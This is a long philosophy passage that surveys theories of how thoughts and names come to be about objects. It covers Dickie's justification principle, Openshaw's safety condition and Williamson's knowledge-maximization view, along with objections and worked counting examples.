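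Looking rules out a circumstance if she could not have formed her belief in that way if the circumstance had been actual. A circumstance is rationally relevant if she would have to rule it out for her belief to be rational. In ordinary light, looking rules out that the grapefruit is a cube or is lying still. It doesn't rule out an elaborate trick with mirrors, but she doesn't have to rule that out for her belief to be rational. The principle therefore gives a better result than Evans's for the diner who sees a waiter in a mirrored wall. The diner's belief is about the waiter, even though he is wrong about where the waiter is.

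"Every property" is also too broad. The woman can see the grapefruit's shape and movement but not its weight, and the principle covers only properties that she is, in Dickie's phrase, "in the business of" ascribing in this way. This restriction is important in harder cases.

### The Blue Bard

According to Dickie's *Descriptive names*, scholars for over a century used the name "Geraint the Blue Bard" for the unknown author of a series of songs in medieval Welsh. They supposed that he lived in the ninth century, and rival camps gathered extensive evidence that he was an apothecary, a minor aristocrat or a priest. In 1956 it emerged that Edward Williams, a notorious nineteenth-century forger, had written the songs.

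If "Geraint" stood for whoever wrote the songs, all these scholars would have been thinking about Williams. Dickie says that they were thinking about nobody, and her principle explains why. Suppose that one of them found good textual evidence that the author was a priest, and concluded that Geraint was a priest. That evidence does not rule out circumstances in which Edward Williams, who lived a thousand years later, was not a priest. Beliefs formed in this way would have matched him only by a great coincidence.

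A contrasting case is "Tremulous Hand", the name scholars use for the thirteenth-century writer of some 50,000 notes in manuscripts. They know this person only from the notes, which are in a distinctive shaky, left-leaning script. But if they infer from the notes what the writer could read, they will be right about the writer unless something very odd has happened. Someone fits the description in both cases, but only the method used for Tremulous Hand is a good way to learn about whoever fits it.

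Dickie compares this kind of focus to that of a radio telescope, which produces a noisy signal that astronomers have to process before they can learn anything from it about an object in the sky. The focus of someone looking at a grapefruit is more like that of an optical telescope, where the object helps shape the image itself.

A defender of the description theory might say that the scholars had some true beliefs about Williams, such as that he wrote the songs and knew the old metres, along with many false ones. Dickie can reply that historians did not conclude after the discovery that Geraint was Edward Williams, whereas readers who learned who had written *Middlemarch* could say that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans. This is good but not decisive evidence, since the historians may have avoided saying so because it would have made the hoax sound like an honest pen name. Heck first reacted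 to Dickie's claim with "astonished disbelief", then felt confident that the description theory had obvious replies, but now thinks Dickie is probably right.

### The mathematician and the biographer

Dickie's restriction on properties explains how the two readers of Bourbaki's papers could differ, even if the biographer shares all the mathematician's beliefs about who proved what. The mathematician ascribes only theorems and styles of proof, while the biographer also ascribes a birthplace and seven wives. Reading the papers rules out hardly any circumstances in which the group lacks those biographical properties.

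So on Dickie's view, the mathematician can still think about the group, but the biographer's additional beliefs prevent him from doing so. This is hard to accept. If she says that Bourbaki proved a certain theorem and he says "Yes, on page 52", they seem to agree about something. Yet Dickie's view implies that his belief isn't about anything, although he formed it in just the way she formed hers. It would be more natural to say that his belief that Bourbaki proved the theorem is about the group, and that his biography is a fantasy about the same group.

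Dickie can't easily say this, because she assigns an object to a whole body of beliefs at once. She allows that the relevant range of properties can vary with the context, so perhaps the biographer counts as thinking about the group when the conversation is about proofs. But then whether his belief has an object depends partly on what the two of them are discussing, which seems strange. The case is good evidence that people can have a reliable source about some of a thing's properties and not others, but weaker evidence that someone whose beliefs go beyond what the source supports is no longer thinking about the thing at all.

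### Could she easily have been wrong about it?

Openshaw accepts Dickie's verdicts but replaces justification with safety. He thinks we keep beliefs in mental stores, each containing beliefs that we presuppose to be about one thing. Someone who learns that Paderewski the politician was also Paderewski the pianist merges two stores into one, and may have to drop beliefs that conflict. On his view, a store is about an object only if, for a range of relevant properties, it has bases on which a belief that the thing has the property would be safe. Such a belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it on that basis while the object lacked the property.

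A basis is the particular causal route by which someone forms a belief. Openshaw's beliefs about Roger Federer, for example, come from broadcasts, newspapers and watching matches, and none of these has to override the others. The condition also covers beliefs that a person hasn't formed yet but is disposed to form. Something "could not easily" happen if it doesn't happen in any close circumstance, meaning one sufficiently similar to the actual one.

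A safety condition has to take account of a belief's basis, because otherwise it rules out too much. In one of Openshaw's examples, Robin is drinking a glass of pure water, but Sarah would have added an undetectable toxin if she had lost the lottery, which she very nearly did. Robin seems to know that her water is pure, although she could easily have believed this falsely. Openshaw can say that Robin would then have formed her belief by a different causal route, since the liquid would have been different, so the poisoned glass doesn't make her actual belief unsafe.

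However, this answer could make the safety condition trivial. If a change in the water is always a change of basis, no belief about water can be unsafe, because in every case where the belief is false its basis will be different. The condition can rule beliefs out only if we can say which differences in causes make a different basis, and Openshaw leaves this to judgement. Reliability theories of knowledge have faced the same problem for decades.

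Openshaw's condition allows the thinker some false beliefs about the object. Any belief covered by the condition must be true, since every circumstance is close to itself, but the condition covers only a range of the relevant properties. The mathematician may wrongly think that Bourbaki made a silly mistake on page 52, or that Bourbaki invented the sign that warns readers of a tricky step, which comes from a European road sign, but her beliefs about the group are still generally accurate. Openshaw declines to say how many mistakes would be too many, and compares the question to asking how far away the fake barns must be before Henry knows that he is looking at a real one.

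It is fair to leave that boundary vague, since our judgements about these cases are vague too. The words "a range" are a more serious problem. The biographer has reliable beliefs about a range of relevant properties too, the theorems, so the condition as it stands doesn't exclude him. Openshaw means that a person's dispositions must be accurate on the whole, and the biographer's aren't, because he forms beliefs too readily. But then what matters is the proportion of dispositions that are accurate, rather than whether there is an accurate range, and it isn't clear how to count them. For example, a belief in seven marriages could count once or seven times.

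The condition is also too easy to satisfy for someone with no dispositions at all. A person staring at a cup in a drugged stupor, forming no beliefs about it, has no relevant properties to get wrong. Openshaw therefore requires that someone who thinks about a thing she sees be at least disposed to form beliefs about its location. She may be wrong about it, as the diner was, as long as enough of her other beliefs are right.

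He argues that people can satisfy the condition without being able to tell that they do. In one example, Lauren takes home bathroom tile samples, one ultramarine and one International Klein Blue. A friend keeps rearranging them and asking her to pick out one or the other. She gets it right every time, but her friend doesn't tell her so, and for all she knows she has been mixing them up. When she later remembers one tile as the prettier, she seems to be thinking of that tile. If so, she can know which tile she is thinking of without knowing that she knows. Russell's notion of acquaintance left no room for such doubts.

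### Two jobs for one notion

Distant duplicates are not a problem for Openshaw. The woman's beliefs come from her own cup by a particular causal route. No such route connects her with a duplicate in another galaxy, which could easily have been a different colour without any change in her beliefs.

Openshaw argues that Dickie can't use this answer, even though she also says that forming a belief is a causal process. He imagines a brain in a vat with experiences just like those of someone walking across Port Meadow in Oxford. The brain tries to think "That's a bullfinch". If its way of forming beliefs includes the actual causes of its experiences, then forming a belief in this way entails that it isn't looking at a bullfinch. Its justification would then rule out the situation it takes itself to be in, which can't be right.

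To avoid this, Dickie has to identify ways of forming beliefs by how things seem to the thinker. She also has reason to do so because she holds that someone who mistakes a patch of shadow for a hedgehog can still be justified, since the situation seems to that person just like one in which they are really seeing an animal. But the woman in the kitchen and her distant twin have experiences that seem exactly alike. If the woman's way of forming beliefs consists only in how things seem to her, it can't favour her own cup over the duplicate, and her thoughts would have no object if the duplicate existed.

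This is a strong objection to the principle as Dickie states it. She could answer it by using two notions instead of one, so that how things seem to a person determines whether that person is rational, and the causes of the person's beliefs determine which object they are focused on. This would fit Dickie's examples well, but justification would then do much less to explain what a thought is about.

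### The circle

In *Aboutness and Justification*, Ninan (2016) sets out a more basic worry, which is that Dickie's explanation is circular. On Dickie's view, the woman's belief is about this cup because anything that justifies her in believing that it is empty has to rule out relevant circumstances in which this cup isn't empty. It has to rule those out because her belief is false in them. Presumably, her belief is false in them because it is about this cup.

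One could reply that her belief is false in those circumstances because its content is that this cup is empty. But if we may appeal to the belief's content, we can explain directly why it is about the cup, without appealing to justification. Ninan also points out that a true "if and only if" claim need not explain anything. Socrates exists if and only if the set whose only member is Socrates exists, but it doesn't follow that he exists because the set does.

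Dickie accepts that neither aboutness nor justification comes first, but denies that this is a vicious circle. In Dickie's *A virtuous circle*, she says that she isn't explaining justification in terms of truth. The principle that justification leads to truth is a test, which any good feature of a belief has to pass before we can count it as justification. The feature that she proposes comes from a need. Dickie, in *'This'*, applies the proposal to beliefs about things we see:

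1. The mind has a basic need to think about things outside itself.
2. This need guides people when they form beliefs about what they are attending to, which gives those beliefs a weak kind of justification.
3. As a matter of fact, beliefs formed in this way reliably match the thing attended to, provided that it is an ordinary material object.
4. So, by the official principle, the beliefs are about that thing.
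5. Most of the things that people attend to when forming such beliefs are ordinary objects, so this way of forming beliefs reliably meets the need, which gives the beliefs a stronger justification.

Dickie (2017), in *The mind needs to think about things outside itself*, models weak justification on archery. Robin Hood's intention to hit a target guides what he does with the string and the arrow. A hopeless archer with the same intention also has some justification for his movements, which he would lack if he were just waving his arms about. A skilled archer's justification is stronger because his movements are a reliable way to hit the target.

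Dickie admits that her five steps use "justified" in two senses, since having a reason to do something is different from having a reason to believe something. She defends moving from the first to the second by the results. If we count guidance by the need as a justification for belief, we can explain what the beliefs are about, and they turn out to be reliably true.

Jones (2017), in *Review of Imogen Dickie, Fixing Reference*, objects that this justifies at most the activity of forming beliefs, not the beliefs that result. Suppose someone looks at an orange in good light and comes to believe that it is blue. Her belief represents something outside her mind, so it meets the need just as well as a belief that the thing is orange, but nothing she sees justifies it. Jones suggests as a remedy that people need to represent things accurately. This makes good sense, since anyone who wants to eat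 an orange has a use for accurate beliefs about which things are oranges. But the need is then defined partly in terms of truth, and a belief's truth depends on what the belief is about, so Ninan could raise his circularity objection here too.

Critics also question the need itself. Ninan finds it far from obvious that minds can have needs. Heck thinks that a hunger for things to think about is a luxury most people in history could not have had, and that animals have to represent their surroundings for simpler reasons, such as finding food and getting home. Pepp observes that Dickie could leave out the need and still make the same case for counting beliefs based on perception as justified. If so, the argument doesn't depend on the need.

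Ninan also objects to the move to step 4. A painter might produce a picture of a dog that happens to look just like Rover, a dog she has never met. The picture matches Rover, but she hasn't got Rover's properties right, because it isn't a picture of him. Ninan argues that, in the same way, beliefs that match the grapefruit get its properties right only if they are already about it.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the painter's success is an accident. The woman's beliefs match the grapefruit reliably, so if it stopped rolling, she would stop believing that it was. If the painter's hand had followed Rover's appearance in that way, so that mud on Rover led to mud in the picture, we would be much more tempted to call it a picture of Rover.

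Pepp gives a more careful reply on Dickie's behalf. We can read the principle as being about what *would* count as justification, and which circumstances *would* be relevant, if the beliefs were about the grapefruit. We can work that out without assuming that they are about it, so the argument is no longer circular. Looking does rule out enough of the circumstances in which the grapefruit fails to match, so the principle implies that the beliefs are about the grapefruit.

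Even so, Pepp thinks that Dickie's argument doesn't explain as much as Dickie hopes. It shows that whenever someone forms beliefs by looking at an object, those beliefs are about that object. A description theorist could agree, and say that the beliefs are about the object because it fits the description "the object at the other end of this perceptual link". So Dickie has found a principled way to defend her account against counterexamples, but hasn't shown that the perceptual link is what makes the beliefs about the object. Pepp's objection seems right, though few rival theories do better, since most also offer a condition and argue that it has no exceptions.

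### Reliability without knowledge

In these theories, reliability seems to matter more than justification in fixing what a thought is about. Suppose the woman has good reason to think that someone has given her a drug that makes everything look white. In fact nobody has, but she ignores the warning and goes on believing that her cup is white. Her belief is irrational, but it is still about the cup. The person who takes a shadow for a hedgehog may be perfectly rational and yet be thinking about nothing. Dickie can accommodate both cases, because her principle concerns what would happen if the person formed justified beliefs in their usual way. But the woman's belief is about her cup because looking at it is a reliable way to find out about it, whether or not she is entitled to rely on looking at the moment. Heck makes a similar point, that "justification" in the official principle could as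 well mean the way someone forms and maintains a belief.

Rationality still has a secondary role. Listening to other people is a reliable way to learn about Feynman only for someone who takes some care over whom to believe, and looking is reliable only in decent conditions. Corazza (2017), in a review also titled *Fixing Reference*, notes that a blue thing may look violet in odd lighting, so Dickie's account may need a clause about normal conditions. The clause could specify those conditions by what a rational person would have to guard against, which is at least as clear as "normal".

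The reliability Openshaw requires can also fall short of knowledge. Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because there are facades down the road and he could easily have been looking at one of them. But the barn he is in fact looking at could not easily have been a facade, so his belief about that barn is reliable enough to satisfy Openshaw's condition. This is a good result, since his belief is clearly about the barn. Openshaw's version of Russell's Principle therefore requires less than knowledge in the usual sense. Openshaw can rightly say that such links normally produce knowledge, but the condition itself doesn't mention it.

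Neither theory answers the permutation argument. Heck notes that Dickie takes for granted what a thinker's predicates stand for, and Openshaw takes this for granted too. On the shifted assignment, "Ada" stands for Ben, and the sense of "has red hair" shifts as well. As long as nobody changes seats, someone who looks at Ada and judges "Ada has red hair" will be right about Ben in the shifted sense just as reliably as she is right about Ada in the ordinary sense. Reliability alone therefore can't determine whether she is thinking about Ada or Ben. One could add that the object must be the thing she is looking at, but that would be a further causal condition, which doesn't follow from getting the object's properties right.

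Dickie says, in reply to a reader's question about Williamson, that she could restate her view with knowledge in place of justified belief. The restated view would still not be a form of knowledge maximization, because it would identify the object of thought as the one a particular way of forming beliefs is focused on, rather than the one that would give the thinker the most knowledge. But it would still take the predicates as given, whereas a theory that interprets names and predicates together has to compare whole assignments of reference.

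## Assigning content so that the thinker knows as much as possible

In 1974 David Lewis described an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man, such as how he moves, what sounds he makes and what light reaches his eyes, but nothing about his mind or language, not even what his predicates mean. Lewis asked how she could work out from those facts what the man believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Philosophers call this problem radical interpretation.

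### The principle of charity

Suppose the man utters a certain sentence whenever it rains. The interpreter could work out what the sentence means from what he believes, or what he believes from what it means, but she starts out knowing neither. Donald Davidson's solution was to assume that the man is mostly right. Since he accepts the sentence in the rain and rejects it in dry weather, she takes it to mean that it is raining, and takes him to believe that it is raining when he accepts it.

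This assumption is the principle of charity. According to Jackman's *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (2003), N. L. Wilson first proposed it as a rule for names. On Wilson's rule, a name stands for whichever individual makes the most of the speaker's statements true. Davidson applied charity to whole languages. He argued that beliefs come in clusters, so he could credit someone with a belief about rain only if that person shared many of his other beliefs.

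Quine usually treated charity as a rule of thumb, remarking that bad translation is more likely than extreme silliness in the person one is translating. For Wilson, Davidson and Lewis, charity also helps determine what a sentence means. On their view, the man's sentence means that it is raining because the interpretation that best satisfies charity and any other correct principles gives it that meaning, whether or not anybody ever interprets him. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, calls such views interpretationalist.

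If charity partly determines content, people can't be wrong about nearly everything. Davidson once speculated that nobody had ever believed the earth was flat, because nobody could be so wrong about the earth and still be thinking about it, as Siantonas (2023) recalls in *Knowledge and Content*. Most people would say that plenty of people did believe it.

### Emanuel, Celia and Elsie

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson describes a man named Emanuel who wrongly thinks he can read people's lives in their faces. Emanuel looks at a stranger, Celia, and makes many judgements of the form "She is such-and-such" about her character and history. All of them are false of Celia but, by coincidence, true of Elsie, a woman he has never seen or heard of.

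Suppose Emanuel makes forty of these judgements and one more, "She is standing in front of me". He is right once if "she" stands for Celia and forty times if it stands for Elsie. A principle that simply maximizes true belief therefore makes Elsie the referent. Williamson calls this "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad", since Emanuel plainly has no beliefs about Elsie.

A causal theorist can say that Emanuel is thinking about Celia because he is looking at her. Williamson agrees that this link matters but asks why it does when other causal links don't. For example, Siantonas imagines a version in which the woman Emanuel hasn't seen was a nurse at Celia's plastic surgery, and so helped to cause the features that prompt his guesses. A purely causal theory also does little to explain how we think about numbers.

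Williamson proposes maximizing knowledge instead. Emanuel can know by looking that Celia is standing in front of him. If "she" stood for Elsie, his forty judgements would be true, but they would be lucky guesses and he would know none of them. The proposal therefore makes Celia the referent, since he then knows one thing rather than nothing. Williamson also concludes more generally that a causal connection to a thing carries reference to it if, and roughly only if, it can carry knowledge of it. He says the same of non-causal connections, which allows for reference to numbers. As McGlynn points out, this claim about connections doesn't entail that reference maximizes knowledge, so one could accept the first without the second.

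The example favours knowledge over true belief less than it seems to. Al-Khalfa observes that if we take Emanuel's beliefs as given and ask only what his words mean, he has no beliefs about Elsie for his sentences to express. A rule that maximizes the expression of the speaker's true beliefs then also selects Celia. The example favours knowledge only if the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together.

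Williamson considers a harder version, in which Emanuel does know Elsie and knows that all forty things are true of her. Emanuel looks at Celia and makes the same forty judgements. He is still thinking about Celia, but if "she" referred to Elsie, his words would seem to express a great deal of knowledge. Williamson replies that they wouldn't express that knowledge, because Emanuel's knowledge of Elsie doesn't cause these judgements. This gives the right result, but it relies on a causal condition as well as a count of what Emanuel knows.

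### Mountains and the oasis

Williamson also wanted the principle in order to answer philosophers who deny things that almost everyone believes. Terry Horgan argues that there are no mountains, and Paul Churchland that there are no beliefs or desires. Williamson calls them judgement sceptics, because they question our ordinary ways of applying concepts. He thinks the idea that we are brains in vats is far-fetched enough to dismiss, but the idea that some culture systematically misapplies its concepts is not, and we could be that culture. To claim that we are the exception would be special pleading, so he looks for a reason to think that beliefs in general tend to be true.

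Evolution seems to supply one, since creatures with false beliefs should die young. Siantonas illustrates Williamson's objection with a thirsty traveller who has an oasis to her north. She believes that *Question Time*, a British political panel show, is being filmed there, and she wants to be in the audience. She also believes that audience members take a drink to show they are ready to ask a question. These false beliefs will lead her to walk north, drink and survive.

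Suppose we systematically replace each proposition with another, as when "I am at the oasis" replaces "I am in the audience". Call a belief true\* if its replacement is true, and call a goal good\* for someone if its replacement is good for her. An agent with true\* beliefs who wants what is good\* for her will end up with what is actually good for her, just as she would if she had true beliefs and wanted what was good. So survival doesn't explain why our beliefs are true and not merely true\*. Something else has to connect their content with our surroundings, and for Williamson it is the principle that the correct interpretation maximizes knowledge. If that principle is part of what content is, he argues, beliefs tend by their nature to be knowledge, and so to be true. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), he claims only that this explains why the sceptic's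 scenarios don't warrant scepticism. It doesn't explain how anyone knows any particular thing.

Even the limited claim needs another premise, because most of a community's beliefs might still be false on the interpretation that has its members knowing as much as possible. McGlynn thinks we should want to allow this, since people in the past probably did have mostly false beliefs about religion or science. Williamson had noticed a related danger, that maximizing knowledge might lead us to interpret Stone Age people as talking about quantum mechanics, so he also gave some weight to the naturalness of the reference relation. McGlynn replies that this may stop us from crediting them with quantum mechanics but doesn't ensure that we credit them with the false theories they actually held.

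McGlynn also doubts that judgement sceptics have enough in common for one answer to work against them all. Horgan argues that mountains would have to be vague objects and that the world can't contain vague objects. Churchland argues that our everyday psychology is a failing theory. Neither argument depends on imagining a culture whose judgements are mostly wrong. An answer to Horgan has to address vagueness, and a principle about content doesn't help with that.

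### Rabbits and the flies that follow them

Lalumera (2007), in *Reference, Knowledge, and Scepticism about Meaning*, uses the principle against semantic indeterminacy instead. A standard permutation of referents could make "rabbit" stand for Yasuhiro Nakasone, a former prime minister of Japan, without changing which sentences are true. But someone who watches a rabbit cross a field can't learn about Nakasone by looking, so interpreting the word as standing for the rabbit credits them with more knowledge.

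The fly that accompanies rabbits is a harder rival to rule out, since anyone who can learn about the one can usually learn about the other. Lalumera replies that knowledge comes in degrees, so candidates can have different weights, and that rabbits are presumably more salient to creatures like us. But then the choice between the rabbit and the fly depends on salience, not knowledge. Knowledge doesn't help rule out Quine's stranger proxies either, because anyone who knows that the cat is asleep can easily work out the corresponding truth about the universe minus the cat.

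Lalumera also reverses Williamson's argument. He used the principle that content maximizes knowledge to infer that beliefs tend to be true, whereas she treats that tendency as evidence for the principle. She needs another explanation of why beliefs tend to be true, so she goes back to their usefulness. To block the objection about true\* beliefs, she rejects its premise that agents act so as to believe that they are doing what they have chosen to do. She says instead that agents intend to do what they have chosen to do.

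The traveller's case doesn't depend on the premise that Lalumera rejects. "I walk north" can mean that she walks north on both interpretations, with only the destination changing. She can therefore form the intention Lalumera requires and still have false beliefs about where she is going. Even if beliefs tend to be true, good eyesight and sound reasoning could be the cause. Lalumera grants that the principle would be only one factor among several and that her argument is defeasible.

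### A mirror, a drug trial and two sweets

McGlynn questions whether knowledge helps fix reference. Suppose Emanuel sees Celia only in a mirror. He makes the same forty false judgements about her life, and his only other judgement, that she is standing in front of him, is now false too. He knows nothing on either assignment, but he still seems to be thinking about Celia. The causal facts alone determine that he is thinking about her, and McGlynn asks why we shouldn't say the same about the original case.

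Someone might doubt that Emanuel could look at Celia without noticing, say, the colour of her hair. McGlynn therefore offers a case in which the thinker can make as many judgements as she likes. Jane has taken a hallucinogen in a drug trial and sees several people in her cubicle. Only one of them, Helen, is real, and Helen looks no more solid than the rest. Jane knows that the drug causes hallucinations, yet she keeps looking at Helen and makes the true judgements "She is beautiful", "She is freckled" and "She has green eyes".

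McGlynn gives two reasons for denying that Jane knows any of them. She has good reason to distrust her eyes, and she could easily have been looking at one of the hallucinations, in which case her judgements would not have been true. Under an ordinary safety condition, those other judgements wouldn't matter, because they wouldn't have been about Helen. But there is reason to broaden the condition to cover similar beliefs with different contents. Otherwise anyone who guessed the right answer to a sum would have a safe belief, since that answer couldn't have been false.

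If Jane knows nothing about Helen, her perceptual link to Helen lets her refer to Helen without giving her knowledge, contrary to Williamson's claim about channels. The case is a weaker objection to maximization. If Jane would know nothing whoever "she" stood for, Helen ties with every other candidate, so the principle doesn't pick a referent at all, rather than picking the wrong one. But Jane is definitely thinking about Helen, so something other than how much Jane knows must make Helen the referent.

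A defender might say that these examples treat single uses of "she" in isolation, but an interpreter should look for the rule that governs the pronoun across all its uses. McGlynn acknowledges this reply but sets it aside because it applies equally to Williamson's original example. The reply may also remove the reason for preferring knowledge to truth. Most people who describe a woman in front of them are largely right about her, so the rule that "she" stands for the woman the speaker is attending to would probably make most such statements true, even though it makes Emanuel wrong forty times.

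M. G. F. Martin raised a different difficulty. In Siantonas's version, Lucy is looking at two sweets that are exactly alike. She thinks "That is pink" about the one on the left and has no other thoughts. She can see that both sweets are pink, so she would have one piece of knowledge whichever sweet "that" stood for.

Williamson answers that Lucy has opened a temporary mental file whose main causal connection is with the left sweet. If she had formed more beliefs, for instance about where the sweet was, the file would have come to contain knowledge of the left one, and "that" would have stood for the left sweet. A relation that picked out the left sweet in those nearby circumstances but the right one in the actual case would be oddly disjointed. Since reference is a natural relation, "that" stands for the left sweet in the actual case too.

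The same answer might work for Jane, whose link to Helen would have given her knowledge in better circumstances. McGlynn admits that he can't find a counterexample to this weaker claim, but he thinks it is too weak to matter, because one could accept it without believing that reference and knowledge are especially closely connected. It also doesn't help against the judgement sceptic. Even if a thought has an object only when it could have led to knowledge, it doesn't follow that many of our thoughts are knowledge.

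A referee suggested to McGlynn that the requirement could apply to types of link. Normally, looking at things produces knowledge, so Jane's link could carry reference even though it fails to produce knowledge this time. McGlynn answers that we would have to know whether the relevant type is looking or looking while drugged, and that "normally" must not just mean "when it produces knowledge".

McGlynn is right that the weaker claim doesn't help against scepticism. But it still explains, without appealing to maximizing knowledge, why the woman in the kitchen is thinking about her cup and not about its potter.

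### When the meaning of a word drifts

Maximizing knowledge also seems to conflict with content externalism, which Williamson accepts. Dohrn's *Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism* describes a mathematician, Alfred. At first, everyone around him uses "polygon" for any closed figure with straight sides, and Alfred knows a great deal about polygons, including that triangles are polygons. Over the years, other people come to use the word only for figures with at least five sides, but Alfred doesn't notice. According to externalism, his word eventually takes on the new meaning too, so when he says "Triangles are polygons", he expresses a false belief. But he might well know more if his word had kept its old meaning, in which case the principle would require us to interpret him with the old meaning.

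A maximizer could point out that Alfred would quickly take back what he said if someone told him how others now use the word. Dohrn replies that Alfred would do so because he wants to talk as other people do, not because he had learned anything about triangles. If content were assigned to maximize his knowledge, it would be hard to see why he should defer to anyone. Naturalness doesn't help either, since both meanings are perfectly natural.

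The maximizer could instead count what the whole community knows. Dohrn objects that a community's knowledge depends on what its members know, so reinterpreting Alfred alone would still increase the total. This objection assumes that each speaker's words can be assigned meanings separately, but Williamson holds that people use words as words of a public language, whose meanings depend on everyone's use. If "polygon" must have a single meaning for everybody, Alfred's loss under the new meaning may be trivial compared with what his neighbours would lose under the old one. So Alfred's case need not refute the principle if it applies to communities, provided that the count gives the right results.

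### Jones, Smith and the leaves

Al-Khalfa counts the thinker's knowledge in an example adapted from Kripke. A man meets Jones, a butcher, at the market and gets to know him. The next day he sees Smith in the distance raking leaves, mistakes him for Jones and accepts "Jones is raking leaves". In a sense he is talking about Smith, but the name still stands for Jones, so if Jones is asleep in bed, the sentence is false.

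Suppose the man knows only that Jones is Jones, that Smith is Smith, that Smith is raking leaves and that Jones was at the market. He accepts eight sentences, in which "this guy" stands for Smith, the man he is looking at. The table shows which piece of his knowledge, if any, each sentence expresses on the right assignment and on the wrong one.

| Sentence he accepts | If "Jones" stands for Jones | If "Jones" stands for Smith |
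|---|---|---|
| Jones is Jones | Jones is Jones | Smith is Smith |
| This guy is this guy | Smith is Smith | Smith is Smith |
| Jones is this guy | none | Smith is Smith |
| This guy is Jones | none | Smith is Smith |
| Jones is raking leaves | none | Smith is raking leaves |
| This guy is raking leaves | Smith is raking leaves | Smith is raking leaves |
| Jones was at the market | Jones was at the market | none |
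| This guy was at the market | none | none |
| **Sentences that express knowledge** | **4** | **6** |
| **Different truths expressed** | **4** | **2** |

If we count the sentences that express knowledge, there are 6 on the wrong assignment, where "Jones" stands for Smith, and 4 on the right one. Because the man takes Smith for Jones, he accepts two sentences for each thing he learns about Smith, one with "this guy" and one with "Jones". Both express knowledge if "Jones" stands for Smith, but only the one with "this guy" does if "Jones" stands for Jones.

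The gap grows as he learns more about Smith. Suppose a painter has asked him to memorize how Jones looks and moves, and he spends the day watching Smith by mistake. If he learns just three more facts about Smith, he knows 12 things on the wrong assignment and only 7 on the right one. It seems absurd that he could change what a name stands for just by learning more about the person he is watching.

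Counting different truths removes this double counting. The right assignment then wins by 4 to 2, and by 7 to 5 after the afternoon of watching. (This assumes that "Jones is raking leaves" and "This guy is raking leaves" express the same truth if both are about Smith.) But this advantage disappears if the man has another way of talking about Jones. Suppose that at the market he also accepted sentences about "that guy", meaning Jones, and now thinks that that guy is this guy. Sentences with "that guy" can then express everything he knows about Jones, even if "Jones" stands for Smith, so the two assignments tie at 7. The name "Jones" could stand for anything without lowering the total. Breaking the tie by counting sentences would make things worse, since the wrong assignment wins that count by 14 to 11.

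Another tie arises if we swap the two referents in the example without "that guy", so that "Jones" stands for Smith and "this guy" for Jones. The man says the same things about each of them, so for every sentence that stops expressing knowledge, another starts to. The score is 7 to 7 on both ways of counting. If he hadn't confused the two men, the swap would have removed nearly all the knowledge his sentences express.

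These examples keep the right meanings for "market", "leaves" and every other word not in question. A maximizer who can't assume those meanings also has to exclude bizarre assignments, such as one that makes each sentence mean a different mathematical truth the man knows.

### A hundred speakers, and Marco Polo

Pooling everyone's sentences and knowledge doesn't help, because the pool can have the same problems as one confused man's sentences and knowledge. Al-Khalfa therefore also tries scoring an assignment for each speaker separately and adding up the scores. Suppose each of a hundred speakers knows ten facts about Jones. Thirty of them have mistaken Smith for Jones, and each of the thirty has learned a hundred facts about Smith in a single day.

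If "Jones" stands for Jones, the thirty express their knowledge of Smith in 3,000 sentences, and the whole community expresses its knowledge of Jones in another 1,000. The seventy who aren't confused can add "Jones is not this guy", which brings the total to 4,070. If "Jones" stands for Smith, the last 1,070 sentences no longer count, but the thirty score twice for every fact about Smith, for a total of 6,000. (Whatever the other seventy know about Smith adds equally to both totals.) So a misinformed minority would change in one day what the name stands for when anyone uses it. Counting truths avoids this, but the tie returns if speakers have another way to refer to Jones, however many of them are confused.

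Knowledge maximization might seem better suited to explaining how names change their bearers, as "Madagascar" did. In Al-Khalfa's version of that story, Marco Polo lands on the island days after hearing the name from sailors, takes the island to be the place they meant, and settles there for good. When he arrives, his use of the name still refers to part of the African mainland. By the time he is eighty, it refers to the island, about which he now knows far more.

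| | Mainland | Island | Correct bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, counting sentences | 5 | 6 | Mainland |
| On arrival, counting truths | 5 | 2 | Mainland |
| At eighty, counting sentences | 8 | 12 | Island |
| At eighty, counting truths | 8 | 5 | Island |

Counting sentences gives the right answer for Marco Polo at eighty but not on arrival, and counting truths does the reverse. Neither method explains why the name should take years to change its bearer. If Polo had learned everything about the island on his first day, counting sentences would already assign the name to the island, though it would still stand for the mainland.

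Al-Khalfa argues that maximizing true belief would work no better. Whatever the man by the leaves knows, he also truly believes, so one can construct parallel cases in which the scores are identical. Determining knowledge and meaning together, as Davidson and Williamson hoped to do, doesn't help either. Two complete interpretations of the man could both be right about everything he knows and differ only over whether "Jones" stands for Jones or Smith. Something other than his knowledge must then favour the correct one.

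### What a defender could change

The defender might insist, as Williamson did about Emanuel, that a sentence expresses a piece of knowledge only if the speaker accepts it because of that knowledge. This excludes the assignment of mathematical truths, since the man accepts "This guy is raking leaves" because of what he sees, not because of anything he knows about numbers. It may also exclude the swap, on which he infers the truth that Smith is raking leaves from the falsehood that Jones is, since people don't normally gain knowledge by reasoning from falsehoods. But he accepts "Jones is raking leaves" because he sees Smith doing it, so the condition leaves the wrong assignment with all its extra points and doesn't break the tie that "that guy" produces.

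Naturalness can't choose between the two men by itself, because Smith is no less natural a thing to refer to than Jones. But the defender could use naturalness as Williamson did for Lucy's sweets. If the man had walked a little closer, he would have seen that he was looking at a stranger, and then the number of sentences would have favoured Jones. A relation that is constant across such circumstances would also connect the name with Jones when the man makes his mistake. Marco Polo's mistake could not have been corrected so simply after sixty years on the island, which may be why his word came to refer to something else. This seems to me the most promising way to keep the principle, though it relies on knowledge people would have had in other circumstances, and McGlynn's charge of dilution applies to it too.

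Siantonas builds such circumstances into the principle by proposing that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is best disposed to know. A traveller will generally learn more about trains from the timetable boards than from overhearing the station staff, even if the boards are sometimes wrong, so other things being equal, we should interpret him as believing the boards. Likewise, the man's habit of using "Jones" when he thinks he recognizes the butcher is a much better way to learn about Jones than about Smith, however much it has taught him about Smith today. On this view, knowledge still helps determine reference, but the number of things the man actually knows no longer matters. We also need to say which of his habits count, and over what range of circumstances, much as Openshaw had to say which differences in causes give a belief a different basis.

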